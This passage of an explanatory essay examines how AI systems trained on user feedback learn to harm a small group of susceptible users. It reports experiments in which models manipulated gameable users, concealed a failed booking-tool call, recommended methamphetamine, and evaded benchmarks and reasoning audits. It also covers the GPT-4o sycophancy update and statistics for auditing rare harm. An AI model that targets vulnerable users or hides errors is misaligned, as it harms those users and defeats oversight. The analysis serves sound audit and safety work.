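The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the starting model on the benchmarks, or slightly better, partly because no benchmark prompt contained the cues that set off its harmful behavior. In a separate check, a model trained on mixed users advised a person against trying methamphetamine. When the researchers added two character traits typical of gameable users and asked the same question, it recommended the drug. They guessed that adding such traits to every benchmark prompt would produce much more sycophantic and toxic results.

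The missing cues cannot fully explain why the benchmarks showed so little harm. Even the model trained only on gameable users, which had no training incentive to hide harmful behavior, scored only moderately worse on two benchmarks and no worse on the third. Friendly encouragement to gamble contains no toxic language and has little to do with quiz questions, so the benchmarks were largely measuring the wrong harm. An average over the right harm would have revealed more. If the test had included gameable users in their true proportion, and the model had harmed nearly all of them and nobody else, a judge that recognized the harm would have found an overall rate of about 2%, which is too high for the top grade in *AILuminate*.

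Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped much either. The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and only rarely expressed a wish to exploit anyone. In one extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user. The model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. An auditor who searched the reasoning for malicious intent would mostly have found expressions of concern. The researchers also acknowledge that written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

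### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training, using two public collections of human judgments about which responses are better or safer. This reduced harm slightly in some environments but was not very effective, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix. The harmful behavior remained in the therapy-talk environment.

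The benchmark scores nevertheless improved (last row of the table), probably because safety data, much like benchmark prompts, consist of general requests without notes about the user. Safety data teach the model to respond well to such requests, while ratings from gameable users still reward harmful responses in therapy conversations. A model can do well on both the safety data and the user ratings by behaving differently in the two contexts. A developer who relied on these benchmarks would have concluded that the fix had worked.

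The second fix was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers compared four versions:

- The judge gave a simple verdict of harmful or harmless.
- The judge gave the same verdict after reading a long list of principles.
- The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and any conversation above 2 was out.
- The judge gave a simple verdict, and harmful conversations went into the training data as bad examples.

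Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every environment, and using the finer scale together with the bad examples did not give the benefits of both. The researchers had expected filtering to work much better, and found that it failed in different ways in different environments.

In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed subtle manipulation. It let many problematic conversations through even though it could see the booking tool's error message and its instructions gave hiding errors as an example of deception. One user was considering a film festival pass but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. After unfiltered training, the model invented a weekend pass for $50. After filtered training, it agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. Neither response mentioned that the tool had failed. Because the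 filter kept lies from being rewarded, discouraging the user became the best way to avoid admitting an error that would annoy them.

In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model became harmful even though the conversations left after the judge's filtering were much less harmful. It may have learned from the borderline cases. If a slightly indulgent response regularly gets a better rating than a slightly firmer one, training pushes the model toward indulgence, possibly beyond anything in the filtered data. If so, removing every harmful example would not be enough, and developers would also have to check which of the harmless responses their users preferred.

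The researchers recommend inspecting what the model says in conversations like those used in training. With this method, the same judge could detect the harm in therapy-talk, though not reliably in booking-assistance. But normally only the developer has the training conversations. An outside auditor with black-box access would have to guess which features of a user matter, and few would have guessed correctly in the favorite-color experiment.

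### Larger models and another training method

Like Llama, Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters became more harmful after training on feedback from gameable users. All of these models are small by current standards, so it matters whether the effect grows or shrinks with size.

Whether larger models target gameable users more seems to depend on the situation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the original environments and made half of the users in each gameable. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated gameable users than others, then correlated this gap with model size. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that larger models targeted gameable users more.

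| Environment | Cue that a user is gameable | Correlation of model size with harm gap |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | Character traits in the notes | −0.84 |
| Action-advice | A message that seeks approval | +0.81 |
| Political-questions | A message that shows entrenched views | +0.72 |

The result for political-questions is fragile, since leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12. The other two are more stable.

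To find out why the direction changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered action-advice step by step until it resembled therapy-talk. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist alone removed the clear link between larger size and more harm. The correlations came close to those in therapy-talk only after the researchers also added notes about the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's tone. This combination is worrying because any chatbot has access to a user's tone, while real users don't come labelled as vulnerable.

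The caution in therapy-talk came from safety training, not size alone. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training targeted gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did.

Larger models' resistance in therapy-talk seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but the difference may lie in the training algorithm. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which generated five responses to each prompt and reinforced the better ones, so a harmful response could influence training only if it appeared among those five. In the earlier experiment, KTO trained the model on the highest-rated conversations from a much larger pool, so a rare harmful response could enter the training data if a user rated it highly. This explanation is plausible, but Eshuijs and colleagues trained only with GRPO, so their results don't test it directly.

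Their runs were also short, with 600 training prompts each. One model with 4 billion parameters had a harm gap that did not grow during the first half of training, but then exceeded those of the two smallest models in its family. Longer training might also have widened the gap in other models that seemed resistant.

The researchers also could not tell in advance which models would learn to target susceptible users. The 4-billion-parameter model and two larger models from the same family all started with a gap of zero but ended with very different gaps. Most existing safety benchmarks did not reliably predict targeting either. Sycophancy scores strongly predicted it in action-advice but not in therapy-talk, and higher scores on a discrimination benchmark went with more targeting in one environment and less in another. A clean audit of the starting model is therefore weak evidence about the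 same model after training on user feedback.

### Simulated users and real ones

All of these training experiments used language models in place of people, but Williams and colleagues argue that their simulated gameable users don't have to be typical. If even a small minority of real users reward harmful responses, the 2% result suggests that a model trained on user feedback could learn to single them out. They expect such a minority because some people like having their views confirmed and some rate a response before its bad effects appear. Users also often cannot see what a system has done on their behalf, and a few may deliberately reward bad behavior.

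This is a good argument that gameable users exist, but weaker evidence of how strong a signal they would give. The simulated users consistently rewarded encouragement of their habit, whereas a real person with a drinking problem might welcome encouragement one day and resent it the next. Real users also leave many conversations unrated.

The simulated ratings also depend heavily on which model plays the user. When Eshuijs and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat the ratings of their simulated users, only 12% of its ratings fell within one point of the originals, compared with 82% of its harm scores. The original harm judge also ranked responses much as three human annotators did, so the harm measurements are fairly solid. The claim that real users would reward the same responses is less well supported.

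Williams and colleagues consider a direct test too costly and possibly unethical, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might learn to harm its users. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right. They consider this result conservative because paid annotators should be harder to manipulate than users. The study is evidence that models can learn to manipulate people, but not that they learn to target susceptible ones. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

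More recent work has measured manipulation of real people without training models on their feedback. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The researchers recorded how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants changed their beliefs or behavior, including in decisions with real stakes. Such experiments can show how well manipulation works on people, but they were not designed to test whether training on those people's ratings would lead a model to single out the most susceptible among them.

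## Evidence of concentrated harm in deployed systems

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a chatbot partly on ratings from real users and released it to hundreds of millions of people. The release was not an experiment, and OpenAI did not measure which users the chatbot harmed. Other studies have measured how unevenly exposure is distributed among users of chatbots, YouTube and Facebook. When a few people account for most of the exposure, an optimizer may have steered it toward them, or they may have sought it out.

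### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that reached all users on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

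The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and others involved memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Users' stored memories also worsened sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so in general.

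Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. The automated tests of its abilities and behavior mostly looked good. The safety tests focused on malicious users, with some attention to high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the tests used to decide whether to release a model tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

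The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A good result was likely whether or not the responses were good for people.

It is unclear how far the harm was concentrated. OpenAI's account does not break the effects down by type of user, and the change in tone seems to have been general, so this is not evidence of targeting like that in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. But the same flattery can harm some users much more than others. Praise for a rash plan to quit a job can do great harm, even though praise for a mediocre poem does little. If most conversations are more like the one about the poem, an average over all of them hides much of the harm even when the model treats everyone alike.

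OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good.

### Conversations that users rate highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The two lead authors were at Anthropic, so this is a developer's study of its own product. To protect privacy, the study used language models to read the conversations. One model filtered out those irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest.

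The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript whether this happened, so they mostly rated the *potential* for it, from none to severe. The table below adds rates for moderate cases from an Anthropic summary.

| Type of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate |
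|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically hands moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 |

The severe rates are less certain than they look. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of human ratings, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. If the model mistook one in ten moderate cases of distorted beliefs for severe ones, those mistakes would make up over half of the cases it rated severe.

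About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software accounted for about 40% of use, so the overall rate depends heavily on how many people ask Claude for help with code. If programmers doubled their use, the overall rate would fall even if nothing improved for people asking about relationships.

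Conversations also had the potential to disempower users more often when the users appeared more vulnerable. Roughly one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. This pattern could occur even if Claude treats vulnerable people no worse than others, because people in a crisis are probably more likely to ask what to do about a partner or a parent, and those are the conversations in which the problem arises. To find out whether Claude does treat them worse, an auditor would have to send the same request with and without signs of vulnerability, as in the matched-résumé experiments.

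Most of the users also asked for the kind of response they got. They asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, what to say and whether to send a message, and they seldom pushed back on the answer. Anthropic describes the pattern as people voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude obliging. That description fits many of these exchanges, but it is less reassuring when a user believes that neighbors and intelligence agencies are conspiring against them and Claude replies that the evidence confirms it.

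Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and either acted on it or clearly embraced it. In 0.018%, they had done something they appeared to regret, such as sending a romantic partner a message Claude had drafted. These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

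The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline, for all three types of disempowerment and consistently across topics. Approval fell well below the baseline when users had acted on Claude's advice or moral judgments and showed signs of regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. A developer who waits for complaints will therefore miss these users.

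This is the best available evidence that some real users reward responses that may be bad for them, as the simulations assume. It is still indirect. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

Whether training on ratings caused the behavior is a separate question. Sharma and colleagues tested this using a preference model (another name for a reward model) trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each, and had the preference model pick the best. Stronger selection neither reduced the share of disempowering responses nor increased it much. Selecting by raw ratings might increase it more.

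Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, users had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### Counting people, conversations and messages

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, so their figures don't show how many people were involved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives shares of both users and messages. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and the Australian Psychological Society used that figure to convert the first two shares of users into numbers of people. The same calculation gives the number for the third share.

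| Sign in what the user writes | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the numbers cannot be added. For suicide, the share of messages counts less explicit signs that the share of users leaves out. OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations produces false alarms, and that its estimates may change a lot as its methods improve.

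OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare, while a newspaper could as accurately report that more than a million people a week discuss suicide plans with a chatbot. The two descriptions differ mainly in the unit. For any kind of harmful or worrying case,

$$\text{share of people affected} = \text{share of cases affected} \times \frac{\text{average cases per person}}{\text{affected cases per affected person}}.$$

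Writing each quantity as a ratio of totals and canceling gives the formula. For psychosis and mania, the share of users is seven times the share of messages, so a user who showed these signs sent, on average, about one flagged message for every seven messages of any kind sent by an ordinary user.

How much people use a system also matters. Suppose 900 people have 10 conversations each with a chatbot and 100 people have 110 each, for a total of 20,000 conversations. Every conversation contains 20 responses. The chatbot harms 20 of these people in half of their conversations, with one harmful response in each of those conversations.

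| What the auditor counts | If the 20 are light users | If the 20 are heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.025% | 0.275% |
| Harmful conversations | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| People harmed at least once | 2% | 2% |
| Average of each person's own harm rate | 1% | 1% |

The chatbot treats the 20 people equally badly in both columns, yet the rate per conversation is 11 times higher when they are heavy users. An auditor can count cases to measure how much harm a system does, but has to link each person's cases to find out how many people it harms, which requires the developer's records and raises privacy problems.

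The weekly figure also leaves the yearly share uncertain. If 0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal planning every week and the user base stayed the same, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they were the same people each week, to nearly 8%, if they were different people each week.

The three kinds of message in OpenAI's table make up at most 0.09% of all messages, so a version of ChatGPT that responded harmfully to all of them and no others would still meet a 0.1% limit on harmful responses.

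The table shows prevalence, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT responded badly. People with psychosis would write to a chatbot even if it answered them perfectly. OpenAI gives only partial information about the harm rate. It estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in recent mental health conversations by 65%, but doesn't give the rate before or after. The rate could have fallen from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%.

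OpenAI also tested the model on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version did so in 92%. The 27% exaggerates how badly the earlier version did with typical users in distress, because the test conversations were unusually hard. The 92% may overstate how well the later version does, since the same definitions of good behavior guided both its training and its grading. Still, a separate test for a small group evidently found a large weakness in a model that was already on the market. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

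### Concentrated viewing on YouTube

Critics have long claimed that YouTube's recommendations lead ordinary viewers to extremist videos. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, tested this with 1,181 Americans who, in the second half of 2020, installed a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them. The researchers weighted the results to represent the US adult population and identified extremist channels from lists by academics, journalists and monitoring groups.

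Only 6% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and such videos made up 0.5% of views. Viewing time was far more concentrated, with 0.6% of participants accounting for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. That is about seven people in this sample, so the exact figure could easily have been different. The researchers note that earlier studies found similar concentration in visits to untrustworthy websites.

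Under their strict definition, a *rabbit hole* meant that someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. They counted both extremist channels and "alternative" ones, a milder category that includes many anti-feminist and "anti-woke" channels. Rabbit holes accounted for 0.01% of video visits but happened to 3% of participants. The second figure is roughly 300 times the first because people watch many videos and need only one such visit to count as affected. For extremist channels alone, the figures were 0.002% of visits and 1% of participants.

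Chen and colleagues argue that the main cause of the concentration was demand, and their evidence is good. Most views of extremist videos came from subscribers to the channel or to one like it, and nearly half came by way of a page outside YouTube. The strongest evidence is the timing of the survey. Most participants had answered questions about sexism in 2018, two years before the researchers recorded their viewing. The model predicts about 5 seconds of extremist videos a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest.

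There is reason to be skeptical of small-group statistics in general. The finding that average exposure is low contradicted a popular belief that the typical viewer was at risk. Concentration alone proves little, because most things people watch have devoted audiences. On YouTube, 1.1% of participants accounted for 80% of views of extremist videos, but only 3.8% accounted for 80% of views of mainstream news, which doesn't show that an algorithm is targeting people with news. An auditor who finds concentrated harm needs to check how concentrated the views of harmless content are before blaming the system.

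But the study does not rule out harm from the algorithm. YouTube had changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of such videos, and the researchers acknowledge that susceptible people may already have been radicalized by then. Someone who discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would count as a willing viewer in 2020. And 41% of the recommendations shown beside extremist videos led to more extremist videos. The small audience already watching them therefore received different recommendations from other viewers, even if its own choices prompted the difference. An average over all recommendations would mostly reflect the 97% of views that were of other kinds of video, where such recommendations rarely appeared.

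### Who chooses the audience for an ad

These causes are easier to separate in advertising, because Facebook users do not normally subscribe to ads. An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and Facebook's delivery algorithm then selects people from that audience, partly by predicting who will find the ad relevant.

For *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023), Ali, Goetzen and colleagues recorded the Facebook ads that 132 Americans each saw on their computers over three months. They sorted more than 32,000 of these ads into categories and asked participants which ones they disliked. Four categories stood out, which the researchers called problematic: deceptive ads, clickbait, ads for products that Facebook may prohibit, and ads on sensitive subjects such as gambling, weight loss and loans.

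Problematic ads made up 12% of what the average participant saw, but some participants saw more than three times the median share. Just 36 people received 80% of deceptive ad views. Part of this concentration reflects how much people used Facebook, since 80% of neutral ad views also went to just 60 people, fewer than half of the participants. To remove that effect, the researchers compared the share of each person's ads that were problematic. It was about 5 percentage points higher for participants born before 1980 than for younger ones.

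Advertisers caused some of this gap, because they aimed clickbait and deceptive ads at older people more often than they did neutral ads. So the researchers looked separately at the roughly one-fifth of ads whose advertisers had kept Facebook's default audience, all adults in the United States. Among these ads, the problematic share was 7.7 percentage points higher for older participants, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 13 points. Because these advertisers hadn't targeted by age, Facebook's delivery algorithm is the most likely cause.

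The panel was small, and the researchers could not see how much each advertiser had paid. The label "problematic" is also broad enough to cover some useful financial products along with exploitative ones. Much of the gap for default ads came from clickbait, which wastes people's time more often than it costs them their savings. The gap for deceptive ads alone was too small to distinguish from chance.

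An experiment can rule out more explanations. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) bought ads from Meta, Facebook's parent company, for pairs of American colleges that offered similar online degrees. One college in each pair was for-profit and had relatively many Black students, and the other was public and had relatively few. The two ads had the same budget and ran at the same time to the same audience, half Black and half white. If more Black users were online that day, or if rival advertisers were outbidding everyone for white users, that would affect both ads equally.

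Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, but it does report their location. The researchers therefore used North Carolina voter records, which list race, to build audiences of Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from other parts. They repeated each test with the areas swapped.

In all six tests with plain, matching ads, Black users made up a larger share of the audience Meta showed the for-profit college's ad than of the audience it showed the public college's ad. The difference was statistically significant in five. The gap grew when the researchers used the colleges' real ads, which often showed students' faces. In one pair, it rose from 7 percentage points to 11. Three more tests used colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their marketing or recruitment. In one of these, 52% of the people who saw that college's ad were Black, compared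 with 44% for the public college's ad.

This is strong evidence that a delivery algorithm can skew who sees an ad even when the advertiser has asked for a balanced audience. Imana and colleagues suspect that the algorithm learned the pattern from past behavior, since for-profit colleges have historically recruited Black students heavily. The harm is less certain. Students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere, but seeing an ad doesn't mean a person will enroll. The difference of 52% to 44% is also moderate and lies between two large groups, so an ordinary comparison by race can detect it.

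Meta already makes such a comparison for some ads. After a settlement with the US Department of Justice, it introduced a system in 2023 that adjusts its bidding when the mix of people who see a housing ad differs too much from a benchmark. It later extended the system to job and credit ads, but not education ads. The system covers gender and estimated race, and according to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), it uses a sample of the eligible audience with a target size of 6,000 users. Meta did not design it to protect narrower groups, such as people who have recently clicked on a scam.

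### Scam ads and the people who click on them

In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported that Meta had estimated, in internal documents he had seen, that its platforms showed users 15 billion scam ads a day. His article is reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. If about three billion people used the platforms daily, that would be an average of five scam ads per person. But according to the documents, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalization system tries to match ads to a user's interests.

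This is the closest parallel in deployed systems to the simulated chatbot that learned whom to manipulate. When a person clicks on a scam ad, the system raises its estimate of their interest and shows them more ads of the same kind, so the people most likely to fall for a scam get the most opportunities to do so. This can happen even if the system has no way to identify scams or gullible people. The feedback comes from the optimizer and not just from heavy use, since two people who spend the same time on Facebook would see different numbers of scams depending on what they had clicked.

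The article does not quantify the effect. An average of five scam ads a day would still describe most people's experience fairly well if a click raised exposure from five to six, but it would be badly misleading if a click raised exposure to 50.

Meta's rules did not prevent this process. Reuters reported that the company banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected scammers more to win an ad auction. Meta says that tests after it introduced these higher prices showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Reuters also reported that in the first half of 2025, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

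Meta disputes much of this. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view, the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. The fall in reports is encouraging, but it is another total. A higher price for suspected scammers works like the fixed penalty on harm in the knapsack model, which eliminates the least profitable harm first. Scammers who pay more per view have a reason to stop targeting skeptical users and keep paying to reach those who have clicked before. Reports could then fall sharply while the people at greatest risk still saw nearly as many scams as before.

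Meta could find out by randomly selecting half of the users who click on a scam ad and no longer using those clicks to personalize their ads. It could then compare how many further scam ads each half sees and how much money each half loses.

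## How many cases an audit needs to detect harm to a small group

Meta could run that experiment because it knows which users have clicked on a scam ad. An auditor who doesn't know which group is at risk has to rely on the average. The average can protect small groups only if it is very low and comes from many cases.

### What a low average guarantees

An auditor can use the ceiling on a subgroup's harm rate, $h_i \le H/p_i$, in reverse, by choosing the highest acceptable harm rate for a group of a given size and working out how low the overall rate has to be. To be sure that the system harms no 2% subgroup in more than 1% of its cases, the auditor needs

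$$H \le 0.02 \times 0.01 = 0.0002,$$

or 0.02%. That is a fifth of the rate *AILuminate* allows for its top grade.

The guarantee covers every subgroup that makes up at least 2% of cases, including groups nobody has thought of, and the auditor needs no information about who the users are. The drawback is that the standard is set for the worst case, in which all the harm falls on one group. A system that harmed every group at the same rate of 0.5% would treat no group worse than the auditor allows, yet its harm rate would be 25 times the limit.

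The guarantee depends on two conditions. The first is that the test cases are a random sample of real use. If a group makes up 2% of real use but only 0.2% of the test, the system could harm that group in 10% of its cases and the measured harm rate could still be only 0.02%.

The second assumption is that the judge can recognize harm in each case. If the judge misses half of the harmful cases in every group, the true rates are double the measured ones. If the judge misses all harm of one kind, such as a price that is unfair only in comparison with another customer's, adding more cases won't reveal it. A judge who wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000 would report a harm rate of 0.1% for a system that causes no harm, so someone has to check the flagged cases.

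### The rule of three

If the true harm rate is $h$, the chance that $n$ independent cases are all harmless is $(1-h)^n$. This falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/h$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So an auditor who finds no harm in $n$ cases can put a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$ on the harm rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To rule out an overall harm rate above 0.02%, the auditor needs 3/0.0002 = 15,000 random cases with no harmful ones. If the auditor knows which group to worry about and can sample it directly, about 300 harmless cases are enough to rule out a harm rate above 1% in that group.

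| Prevalence of the group | Highest acceptable harm rate in the group | Overall rate needed | Harmless random cases needed | Harmless cases needed from the group itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 300 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 30 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.02% | 15,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 300,000 | 300 |

An auditor who knows which group to check can collect fewer cases only if they can sample its members directly. A random sample of 15,000 cases contains about 300 from a group that makes up 2% of cases, so an auditor who can only sample at random still has to collect all 15,000, though only about 300 need judging.

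Anthropic's behavioral audit, with about 4,100 sessions, is too small to provide the guarantee in the third row. Even if its sessions were a random sample of real use, which they are not, finding no instance of some behavior would only show that its rate was below about 0.07% overall and below about 3.7% in any group that makes up 2% of sessions.

A system also has to be much safer than the standard requires to be likely to pass. If its true harm rate is 0.01%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 15,000 cases without harm. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about one in 140,000. The auditor can plan a larger test that allows some harmful cases, but establishing the same bound takes about 23,700 cases if one is harmful and 31,500 if two are.

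These figures assume that cases are independent, but cases from the same person are not independent when the harm depends on who the user is. Suppose the 15,000 cases are 100 conversations with each of 150 people, and the system harms the same 2% of users in every conversation. The effective sample size for this harm is then 150, and there is a 5% chance that the sample includes none of the harmed users and the audit finds no harm.

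### Samples that contain nobody from the group

Many tests are far smaller than 15,000 cases. The chance that a random sample contains nobody from a group with prevalence $p$ is $(1-p)^n$:

| Random cases | Expected number from a 2% group | Chance of none | Expected number from a 0.1% group | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 20 | Almost zero | 1 | 37% |
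| 3,000 | 60 | Almost zero | 3 | 5% |

A test of 200 cases will almost certainly include someone from a group that makes up 2% of the population, but that is not enough to detect harm to the group. The test has an 87% chance of containing at least one harmful case if the system harms the group's members half the time, and a 33% chance if it harms them 10% of the time. Even if one harmful case appears, it looks like a 0.5% error rate, and the auditor can't tell from a single case that the harm is concentrated in one group.

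### Checking many groups at once

An auditor with plenty of data can calculate a separate harm rate for each of many groups, but some groups will look bad by chance. Suppose a system harms 1% of cases in each of 1,000 groups, and the auditor has 300 cases from each group. Each group's sample will contain three harmful cases on average. If the auditor flags every group with seven or more harmful cases, they will flag about 33 groups (3.3%) by chance alone.

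If the system causes harm in 3% of one group's cases, the auditor has an 80% chance of flagging that group, but will also flag about 33 others that the system treats no worse than average.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm across all 1,000 groups, the chance allowed for each group is 0.005%, and the threshold rises from seven harmful cases to 13. But the higher threshold also reduces the chance of detecting the group that the system actually harms from 80% to 12%. Restoring that chance to 80% would take roughly 950 cases from each group instead of 300.

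Adding more groups to an audit makes little difference to the number of cases needed per group. An audit of a million groups would need roughly 1,600 cases from each, and this number can be lower when the groups overlap in a simple way. Finding that many members of a small group is harder, because a random sample would need about 1.6 million cases to contain 1,600 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

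Testing twice often requires fewer cases. The auditor could flag groups at the lower threshold of seven and then draw 300 new cases from each flagged group. On average, about one false alarm would remain after the second test, while the group with the 3% harm rate would have a 64% chance of being flagged both times. The second test needs new cases because the old ones are the reason the group was flagged. This is a basic form of adaptive sampling, in which early results determine what the auditor samples next.

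### Forecasting behavior too rare to sample

A developer may need to know about harm that is too rare to appear in any test it can afford. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such harm from small tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and most of their experiments were on Claude models.

Their method depends on the fact that a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that a response to it shows the harmful behavior. A single harmless response reveals little, but a query that produces harm one time in 1,000 is more worrying than one that does so one time in a billion. The method has three steps:

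1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of every query in the test, and convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
3. Extend the line to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For a broad family of distributions, the share of values above a high threshold falls in a regular way as the threshold rises. Jones and colleagues assume a pattern called a Gumbel tail.

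They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries for each. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because calculating it takes only one pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

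Across a wider range of test sizes and models, they report that 72% of forecasts were that close and that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms. A simpler forecast, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

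They also predicted the share of queries that would produce harm more often than some threshold, such as half the time, using only tests in which no such query had appeared. This forecast is closer to the problem of small groups, because these queries are a small subgroup for which the model repeatedly produces harm. The average error was a factor of six or seven, while the bell-curve forecast was off by a factor of 2,000 or more.

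These results depend on future queries coming from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues only checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test. They also acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme tail. I expect this to make harm from a model that targets a subgroup hard to forecast. Suppose a model behaves harmfully whenever a certain cue appears, and the cue appears in 0.05% of queries. A test of 900 queries has a 64% chance of containing none with the cue. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and extending their trend gives no warning of the roughly 45 queries with the cue among the next 90,000.

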